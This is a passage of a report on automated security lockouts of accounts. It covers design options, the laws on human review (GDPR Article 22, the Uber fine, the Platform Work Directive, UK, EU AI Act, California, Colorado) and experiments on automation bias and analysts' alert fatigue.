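These factors correspond roughly to *E*, 1 − *p* and *D*. The rule has no term for the "probable value" of a safeguard and assumes that asking produces the right answer. If the analyst on duty sees only the text of the alert, asking first mostly adds delay. But a phone call to the student might settle the matter in two minutes.

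*Mathews* also supports instant lockouts less than its result suggests. Before stopping Eldridge's payments, the agency sent him a questionnaire, told him its tentative decision and reasons, and invited him to reply. Someone whose account is locked instantly gets no such notice or chance to reply beforehand.

A closer parallel is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997). East Stroudsburg University in Pennsylvania suspended one of its police officers, Richard Homar, without pay and without a hearing after state police arrested him in a drug raid. The Court unanimously allowed this, largely because an independent body had arrested and formally charged him, which gave some assurance that the suspension was not baseless. A security alert gives no such assurance, because nobody has yet examined what the person did.

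Prosecutors dropped the charges on 1 September, but Homar did not get a hearing until 18 September. The U.S. Supreme Court said the risk of a wrongful loss increased substantially once the charges were dropped, and it returned the case to the lower court to consider whether the university had moved quickly enough. An organisation that keeps an account disabled after the vendor has withdrawn the alert is in a similar position. Its original reason for acting before a review is gone, so the case for a prompt review is much stronger.

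### Between a lockout and a wait

Several designs reduce the harm of a mistake without giving the attacker a free run.

**Step-up authentication**, such as asking for a code from a phone, reduces *E* for most people to the minute it takes to enter the code, but reduces it much less for the courier with the broken phone. It can also fail against attacks that are now common. Kutscher reports that 11% of intrusions in 2025 began with phone-based deception, and an attacker who has just talked an employee through one security prompt may be able to do it again. Kutscher also reports that attackers steal the session tokens of people who have already signed in.

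**Partial containment** removes only the dangerous part of a user's access. A university could stop a student's account from sending mail or downloading files in bulk, but leave the exam platform open. This would suit the five-minute data thefts that CrowdStrike describes, if the thief can't reach the data through the services left open. The organisation needs to be able to restrict each service separately.

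In *Self-Healing by design*, Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen (2026) of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, apply the same idea to ships and aircraft. They argue that overreaction can harm a system just as inaction can. A crew might, for example, override the defence to keep an important radar running even though an attacker has probably compromised it. In their demonstration, a countdown can warn the operator before the software restarts a component. The operator can restart it at once or postpone the restart, though not indefinitely.

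A countdown before a lockout would give a student time to save an essay or ring the help desk. But Finner and colleagues designed their countdown for a trusted operator. On a hijacked account, the person who reads the warning and clicks "postpone" may be the attacker. The warning would have to go somewhere else, such as to a phone number that the account holder registered long before.

**Automatic expiry** ends a measure after a set time unless a person renews it. This caps *E* and keeps a forgotten lockout from becoming a suspension. An attacker can wait for the lockout to end, so the organisation might require a new password at that point.

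**Two-person approval** suits actions that would do a lot of harm if they were wrong and can wait a few minutes, but it adds less protection than people tend to expect. Suppose each of two approvers lets through 10% of mistaken lockouts. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1%. But suppose 80% of the mistakes are obvious and both approvers catch all of those, while each independently misses half of the difficult ones. Each still misses 10% overall, but both now miss 5%. Ghanem applies this reasoning to software and its checkers, arguing that two checks fail together more often than expected if the same cases are hard for both. An approver who can see a colleague's answer will probably be even less independent.

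**Approval lists** name the people or periods for which the software needs human approval before it acts. A hospital might list the staff on duty in intensive care, and a university might list students during their exam hours. The university's security team would need an up-to-date exam timetable.

### What exemptions give to attackers

One objection is that attackers could exploit any exemption. Exam dates are public, so an attacker could wait for the week when the software needs a person's approval to act. A stolen approval list would show which accounts to target. Ghanem accepts the general point and lists delay that benefits the adversary as one reason to give software more autonomy.

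The objection is strongest against lists based on rank. A finance director may dislike lockouts more than anyone, but an intruder in that account could redirect large payments. If *D* is 2,000 and *E* is 300, an alert with a 90% chance of being right gives an expected harm of 1,800 from waiting and 30 from locking the account, so the software should act. A student's account during an exam is a better candidate for exemption, because a lockout would do the student serious harm and an intruder can usually do less with the account.

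Even with an approval list, the software can protect an account by blocking bulk downloads or outgoing mail at once, and wait for a person only before the full lockout. If an analyst is on call during the listed hours, the wait gives the attacker only minutes. That could still be enough for a theft like the ones CrowdStrike reports, so the organisation has to accept some extra risk.

Attackers can also exploit a system that never waits for human approval. Someone who wants a rival to miss an exam may only need to make the rival's account look hijacked, for instance with a burst of suspicious sign-in attempts, so that the software locks it. Ghanem wants organisations to consider this kind of adversarial manipulation before they let software act alone.

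Someone has to decide in advance how much of each risk to accept. Ghanem would let only a named, accountable person change the action envelope, and wants a record of who made each change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests involving lawyers or compliance specialists, alongside the engineers, when designing automated responses. A university could sensibly also include the exams office, which knows when a lockout would do the most harm.

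## Which laws require a human decision or a human review?

Deciding which lockouts may run without a person is also a legal choice. European data protection law, and several newer laws on both sides of the Atlantic, require a person to take part in certain decisions about people. Some of these laws require a person to decide before anything happens to the worker or student, while others let the software act first as long as a person will reconsider the result on request. Legislators seldom had security software in mind, so applying these rules to a locked account takes some interpretation.

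### The general rule in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects.

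According to guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, a decision is "solely automated" unless someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome takes more than a token part in it. If an analyst approves forty proposed lockouts without opening any of them, the lockouts probably still count as solely automated. An automatic overnight lockout also remains solely automated if someone overrides it the next morning, although the override may restore the account holder's access.

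Legal effects are changes to someone's rights or status, such as the end of a contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. The guidelines describe decisions that seriously affect a person's circumstances, last a long time or shut the person out of something, and they list access to jobs and education as examples. A forced password change falls well below this level. A lockout probably reaches it if it makes a student miss a final exam, but probably not if it happens in the summer holidays.

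Article 22 of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

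None of these exceptions clearly covers a security lockout. Regulators doubt that employees can consent freely, because it is hard to refuse an employer. An employer could argue that disabling accounts automatically is necessary for the employment contract, since nobody can work on a network that ransomware has encrypted. That argument may hold for a fast attack at 3 a.m., but regulators read "necessary" narrowly, and the argument is weak if asking for a code or blocking bulk downloads would have been enough.

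Recital 71 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, gives fraud prevention and ensuring "the security and reliability of a service" as examples of purposes for which EU or national law may expressly authorise automated decisions. The recital isn't itself an exemption, so an employer still has to find such a law. A general duty to keep networks secure, like the one in the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, doesn't expressly permit software to shut out a particular person. The Netherlands has a broader provision for automated decisions that are necessary for a legal obligation or a public task, but it excludes profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. A risk score built from a person's habits would probably be profiling.

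Recital 49 of the GDPR describes network security as a legitimate interest, and employers commonly rely on this when they monitor sign-ins. Legitimate interest is a ground for processing personal data, but it isn't one of the exceptions in Article 22.

### When a score is already a decision

Since the Court of Justice gave its judgment in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) on 7 December 2023, it has been less safe for employers to assume that Article 22 has no bearing on a dismissal if an HR officer signs the letter.

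SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and said that it supplied information while its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court. The court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

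The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. They were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the lender generally wouldn't have one.

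An HR department that uses an insider-risk level is in a similar position to the bank that uses the credit score. The level comes from automated processing of an employee's behaviour, which fits the definition of profiling, and dismissal plainly has legal effects. The remaining question is whether HR draws strongly on the level when deciding whether to dismiss someone.

Suppose 40 employees reach the top level in a year and HR dismisses 38 of them. If HR looked only at the level and its label, the case closely resembles *SCHUFA*. But interviews, the copied files and a check on who was using each laptop could also lead to the same 38 dismissals, so the dismissal rate alone can't show how closely the case resembles *SCHUFA*. A better test is whether HR would have reached the same result without the score, and an employer could show this only if the investigators had their own evidence.

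The SCHUFA judgment may not carry over to employers' security tools, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas an employer usually controls both its security tool and its HR department. The employee can therefore demand an explanation from one organisation that is responsible for the whole process, which narrows the gap in legal protection that concerned the judges. A court could leave the score aside and ask whether anyone had really considered the dismissal. If nobody had, the dismissal itself would be solely automated, even if someone had signed it.

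The two approaches give different results when HR considers the case but gives the score most of the weight. Under *SCHUFA*, the score could then be the prohibited decision even though a competent person took the last step. The situation is most like *SCHUFA* when an outside vendor calculates the score and the employer can't see how, as with the "leaked credentials" warnings in Entra. Even then, the vendor may be acting on the employer's behalf, which leaves the employer answerable. *SCHUFA* concerned credit scores, so applying it to security scores is an inference, but one strong enough that an employer shouldn't rely on a final human sign-off.

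### The Uber fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly over drivers' accounts that software had suspended by itself. The fine would be the second-largest yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The association added to its complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring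 data outside the EU.

The latest decision concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the board of Europe's data protection authorities, reports 171 French complainants. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if their ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority found that these fully automated decisions violated Article 22, and that Uber violated Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about them.

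The Dutch authority applied Article 22 to temporary suspensions, even though the driver gets the account back. According to the CNIL, it did so because no human intervened at all and because a driver with a blocked account could no longer take rides or earn money through the platform. Neither regulator mentions a minimum length of suspension in its summary, and the Dutch authority evidently gave weight to what drivers lost while suspended.

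Article 22 may also apply to the courier who loses a weekend's work to a sign-in block. Uber suspected its drivers of fraud, while the courier's platform suspects that someone else has got into the account. But Article 22 depends on a decision's effect and how it was made, so it doesn't require an accusation. A platform could argue that the block was necessary to protect the courier's earnings from a thief, and that defence would be stronger for a ten-minute block than for one that lasts until the support desk opens on Monday.

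Uber disagrees with the decision and the fine. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that it now has human reviews, safeguards and a way for drivers to appeal. Uber was mostly describing its current practice, and did not claim in the statement that a person had checked the suspensions at issue. In a separate case in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already found that some of Uber's deactivations were automated decisions. The EDPB reported in October 2026 that Uber had stopped the violations and had appealed, and that there was no final court decision, so the courts may still reduce or annul the fine. The fine covers ratings as well as fraud, so it doesn't show how large a fine for an unlawful security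 suspension alone would be.

### Platform workers

Couriers and drivers in the EU are also due to get a more specific rule under *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Its rules on those systems protect self-employed workers as well as employees. Under Article 10(5), "a human being" must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision.

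Article 10(5) has no exceptions for contracts or consent, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, and it has none for emergencies. Read literally, it would require a person to look at a hijacked account before the platform could suspend it, even if a thief was about to redirect the courier's pay.

The outcome depends on whether a security block is a "decision to restrict" the account. Asking for a code from the courier's phone probably isn't, at least if the courier has the phone. A platform could also argue that refusing one suspicious sign-in doesn't restrict the account itself. That is reasonable if the courier can keep working on their usual device, but much less convincing if the block locks them out everywhere. It would be safer to let software stop actions such as a change of bank details, and have a person on call decide whether to suspend the account.

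Article 11 adds duties that apply whether software took the decision or only supported it. The worker can ask the platform to explain the decision without undue delay and to provide a contact person who is competent to discuss the case. For a suspension, the platform must also give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. A platform that suspends someone at 11.50 p.m. therefore has ten minutes to send the reasons, and must send them somewhere the worker can still read them.

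If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send an adequately reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it without delay and within two weeks of its adoption. If it cannot do so, it owes the worker adequate compensation.

These two periods start on different days, so the deadline for correcting a mistake can pass before the reply is due. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 11 March. The platform has until 25 March to reply, but only until 15 March to correct the mistake. A platform that waits for complaints before checking its decisions can therefore miss the correction deadline.

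The people who oversee the automated decisions need the training and authority to override them, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing their job. Breaches of these rules can bring fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own reports and covers deactivations for any reason, so it doesn't measure the error rate of security software. But it suggests that a platform that never reconsiders its suspensions would leave many people wrongly excluded.

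The directive doesn't protect students, or workers such as nurses and office staff whose employer isn't a platform. It also excludes services whose main purpose is to share assets, such as holiday flats, or to let non-professionals resell goods. Self-employed people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms don't get the explanation and review in Article 11. Article 10 still applies to them, so a human must make any decision to suspend them.

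Many others will have to wait, because a directive takes effect mainly through national laws. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Haász (2026), drawing on a survey by the news site EUobserver, reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three of these countries, leaving out Lithuania. They also listed eight countries that had published no draft, including Germany and Denmark. Haász reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already meet parts of the directive.

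The Czech government has published a draft law to implement the Platform Work Directive, which would require a human decision before a platform cancels a worker's account. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the law to come into force on 1 January 2027. Until a country has a law implementing the directive, workers there generally can't enforce it against a private company. A courier in Berlin, for example, has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and existing German law.

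### The British reversal

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and isn't retroactive.

The new articles cover the same kind of decision as Article 22 did, but an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It can rely on its ordinary legitimate interests if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including data about health or disability.

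A British university can let software disable a student's account on a legitimate-interest basis if a person will review the case when the student objects. A German university would have to find an exception first. The difference matters less for a student locked out during an exam, because neither law guarantees a human review before the exam ends.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a consultation draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026, describing how it intends to apply the new articles. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, summarises the draft's main points. Under the draft, human involvement has to happen in the individual case, so designing the system beforehand doesn't count. The reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic and limits.

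The draft also leaves out systems that only apply a rule a human has set, such as declining a certain type of payment card. A university's block on all sign-ins from one country might fit this description. A rule that blocks everyone at "high risk" should not be treated the same way, because it depends on a model's earlier rating of each person, which is the most important step to analyse.

The draft also covers decisions that are serious for some people and trivial for others, such as freezing a bank account. It encourages organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can accurately tell the two groups apart. The effects of account lockouts vary in the same way, so a security team that can't see who has an exam or a shift that evening should plan to offer human review to everyone it locks out.

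The guidance on automated decisions is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's list of guidance in preparation, *Technology*, gives winter 2026 as the publication date. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September and has the same powers (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), still listed the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will follow, which the regulator will take into account when it enforces the law. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator was still gathering evidence for the code in the autumn.

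### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems as products. It lists "high-risk" uses of AI and imposes duties on the companies that supply the systems and the organisations that use them. The list includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to inform decisions on promotion and dismissal. It also includes AI that detects prohibited behaviour by students during tests.

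Under Article 14, suppliers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. The overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the employer or university to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

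The EU AI Act doesn't generally require someone to approve each output in advance. A university could let exam-monitoring software flag students automatically and still comply, provided that its staff could understand and reject the flags. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a listed system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

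Some security tools fit this scheme better than others, because the classification depends mainly on what the supplier intends the system to do. A malware detector examines files and isn't intended to evaluate staff. An insider-risk tool that scores each employee's behaviour comes much closer to the employment category, whatever the supplier calls it. Identity protection falls somewhere in between, because it analyses a person's sign-ins to detect intruders.

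The Act's recitals exclude certain security tools, such as biometric systems meant solely for cybersecurity, but contain no general exemption for security software that monitors workers. An employer can also change a tool's status by using it differently. If HR starts using a sign-in risk score to decide whom to discipline, the employer may have given the system a new, high-risk purpose and could then take on the much heavier duties of a supplier.

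These duties don't apply yet. The EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of the Act (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July and moved the start date for employment and education uses to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it probably won't help many people before then. For now, an employee in the EU who wants a person to review an automated lockout has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

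### California and Colorado

US federal law gives people no general right to human review of automated decisions, and the guarantee in *Mathews* binds only public bodies. Some states have started to add protections of their own.

California's privacy regulator has written rules on using automated tools for significant decisions, which include suspending or dismissing a worker and suspending or expelling a student. The rules apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, which also protects their employees and contractors. They came into force on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such tools for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved in the decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other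 relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

A covered business has to give notice before it uses such technology, explain its use on request, and usually let people opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. A security team would have a clear reason to offer the appeal instead, since an attacker who had taken over an account could otherwise opt out of the software that might lock it.

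The rules also exclude firewalls, antivirus programs and spam filters from automated decision-making technology, as long as they don't replace human decision-making. A spam filter that holds back a newsletter is therefore outside the rules. A system that ends a contractor's work because of a risk score could well be covered, even if its supplier sells it as security software. A short lockout is harder to classify, because disabling an account isn't necessarily a "suspension" from the job. A business can also withhold details if disclosing them would weaken its ability to detect or investigate security incidents.

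Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law will cover decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

Colorado's new law depends on whether automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person. This threshold is lower than California's because the law can apply even when a person makes the decision. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) lists the resulting duties: notice, an explanation after an adverse outcome, a chance to correct data, and meaningful human review. An employer who bases a dismissal largely on an insider-risk score would find it hard to deny material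 influence. An hour-long lockout with no further consequences is less likely to count as a consequential decision.

The repealed law excluded cybersecurity and anti-malware tools unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Goodwin notes that the replacement drops the duty to carry out impact assessments. It also makes special arrangements for some sectors, including educational institutions that fall under FERPA, the federal law on student records (Holland & Knight, 2026). A student in Colorado therefore can't assume that the general procedure will apply unchanged.

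### The rules side by side

| Law | Who is protected | What triggers the duty | Human before or after | Time limit or start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone whose data the GDPR covers | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Before, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, after, on request | One month to respond to a request, extendable by two |
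| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, including the self-employed; business users have no Article 11 review | Restriction, suspension or termination of an account or contract, or equivalent harm | Before, with a review afterwards on request | Reasons by the day of effect; reply within two weeks; most states late with their laws |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Anyone whose data the UK GDPR covers | Same kind of decision as under the GDPR | After, on request | In force since 5 February 2026 |
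| EU AI Act | People affected by listed high-risk uses | AI for evaluating workers or monitoring exams, among others | Oversight during use; explanation afterwards | From 2 December 2027 |
| California | Residents, including staff and contractors of covered businesses | Significant decision without real human involvement | After, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Existing uses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
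| Colorado | People facing a consequential decision | Technology that materially influences the decision | After an adverse outcome | Decisions from 1 January 2027, unless the lawsuit delays the law |

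## Do human checks catch the machine's mistakes?

Almost all of these laws rely on a person who can notice the software's mistakes and has the power to correct them. Courts and regulators have begun to say what such a check must involve, but a reviewer can meet every legal requirement and still approve a mistaken lockout.

### The Uber drivers and the team in Kraków

Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers whom it suspected of fraud. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (Van Helden, 2021) reports that Uber accused some drivers of collecting cancellation fees by posing as both passenger and driver, and others of tampering with the app to pick out the more expensive rides. The drivers argued that software alone had decided to remove them, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids.

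Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity. It said a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and two team members had to agree before anyone lost an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

Nobody had tested Uber's claim that two people had to agree, though such a rule sounds like a strong safeguard. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that a Dutch civil court treats a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and that the drivers hadn't contested this one. The three legal scholars also considered the case clear-cut at the time, because a whole team had taken the decisions.

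On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion for three of the four. According to Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, the judges noted that Uber's own privacy statement described the deactivation of fraudulent users as an automated decision, and that the team worked from Kraków, Poland. They found that the team's part in the process had not been shown to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples of drivers the team had contacted between a temporary block and the final decision, and no figures for how many there were.

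BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* discusses each driver separately. Uber's messages to drivers 1, 2 and 4 gave no details of what they had done. The court saw no sign that anyone had contacted them or heard their side, and Uber didn't explain how its employees had influenced the outcome. Driver 3's message did describe the behaviour in question. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough.

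All four cases involved Uber and, according to the company, the same two-person rule. Driver 3's case differed because there was evidence that someone had dealt with that driver individually. A security team is therefore taking a risk if it relies on its protocol to prove that it reviews lockouts. It would do better to show what the analyst looked at in the case and what the account holder said.

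An interview shows that a person took part, but not that the person reached the right conclusion. It can also leave the driver without a right to an explanation, because the court limited that right to solely automated decisions and refused one driver's request for information. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes. The other drivers won their right to information but had trouble enforcing it. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that a court ordered €584,000 in penalty payments that October because Uber had not complied.

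In response to the 2026 fine, Uber maintained that it did not permanently deactivate drivers suspected of fraud without human review, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber*.

### What counts as meaningful involvement in Britain

The British regulator's draft guidance is more specific than the Dutch judgment. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person who is meaningfully involved in a decision should:

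1. review it at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence that outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change it;
4. have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
5. take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. The draft gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee for repeated lateness. If an HR manager looks at the data and then decides to issue a warning, the decision has meaningful human involvement.

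Spot checks don't count as human involvement, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. Ghanem, however, predicts that auditing a sample would catch more mistakes than approving every action. A university that audits a sample may wrongly lock out fewer students, but the regulator would still regard its lockouts as solely automated, so students could ask for a person to intervene.

That later intervention must also be thorough. Under European guidelines that the ICO has quoted, the reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. An analyst who only rereads the original alert and confirms it would not meet this standard.

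Organisations' own reports that they check AI are poor evidence that they check it properly. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of AI adopters said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes the regulator's examination of recruitment, which used evidence gathered from 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many employers called their tools decision support, but Inside Privacy reports that there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice.

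### Experiments with people who review AI advice

Psychologists began studying the problem in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. The students with the aid missed events that it failed to point out (errors of omission) and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it (errors of commission). In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

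Later experiments had more mixed results. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest with people who make such decisions at work, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from each of twelve pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and played a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had performed well.

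About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model's recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias.

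The weak influence still changed who was successful. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, and those who used the generic one favoured men. Reviewers can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still carry its bias into their decisions, because they don't necessarily reject the biased part. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with AI as without it.

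Thirteen participants later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and complained that they never learned whether its recommendations had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

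In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found much stronger deference. They had 528 people screen CVs for sixteen occupations with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases under the most severe bias. Their decisions could follow the AI even when they thought its recommendations were poor.

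A medical trial suggests that professional knowledge offers only partial protection against a machine's mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with twenty hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. For a randomly assigned half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who received only correct advice. The trial was small, but the doctors' situation was similar to that of a security analyst, a trained person who may be given a plausible explanation that contains an error.

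How much work it takes to disagree also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions for labelling images. Participants who had to correct every error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. Many security teams may unintentionally make it harder to disagree than to agree, if an analyst can confirm a lockout with one click but must fill in a form to reverse it.

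These experiments found different levels of deference to machines, which is unsurprising given how much the tasks differ. Hiring professionals may feel they can judge an applicant better than a model can. An analyst faced with a risk score has less basis for disputing it, especially if the vendor doesn't reveal how it calculated the score. That could make deference more likely in security work, but none of the four recent experiments involved a locked account.

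### Analysts and their alerts

Security analysts handle far more alerts than the participants in those experiments did. In a 2023 survey of 2,000 analysts, the security company Vectra AI found that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, and that analysts could not deal with 67% of them. They judged 83% of the alerts to be false. Vectra sells products that promise to reduce this load, and the figures are the analysts' own estimates. At that volume, a team of ten analysts working eight hours each would have 64 seconds to review each alert if they tried to read them all.

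Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about what these alarms really were. Many were "benign triggers", which correctly detect an activity that has a legitimate explanation. The sales manager's alert was one of these, because she had a legitimate reason for copying the files that no log contained.

A controlled experiment by Layman and Roden (2023) tested how false alarms affect the people who check them. Participants sorted simulated intrusion alarms into true and false ones. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. The group with 86% false alarms took 40% longer, and its precision, the share of the alarms it confirmed that were real attacks, was 47% lower. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught.

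The higher share of false alarms, rather than fatigue, could explain most of the lower precision. Suppose analysts in both groups confirm 80% of real attacks and mistakenly confirm 20% of false alarms. When half the alarms are false, 80% of those they confirm are real. When 86% are false, only about 39% of those they confirm are real. So when a larger share of alarms are false, more of the accusations that analysts uphold will be against innocent account holders, even if the analysts are just as accurate.

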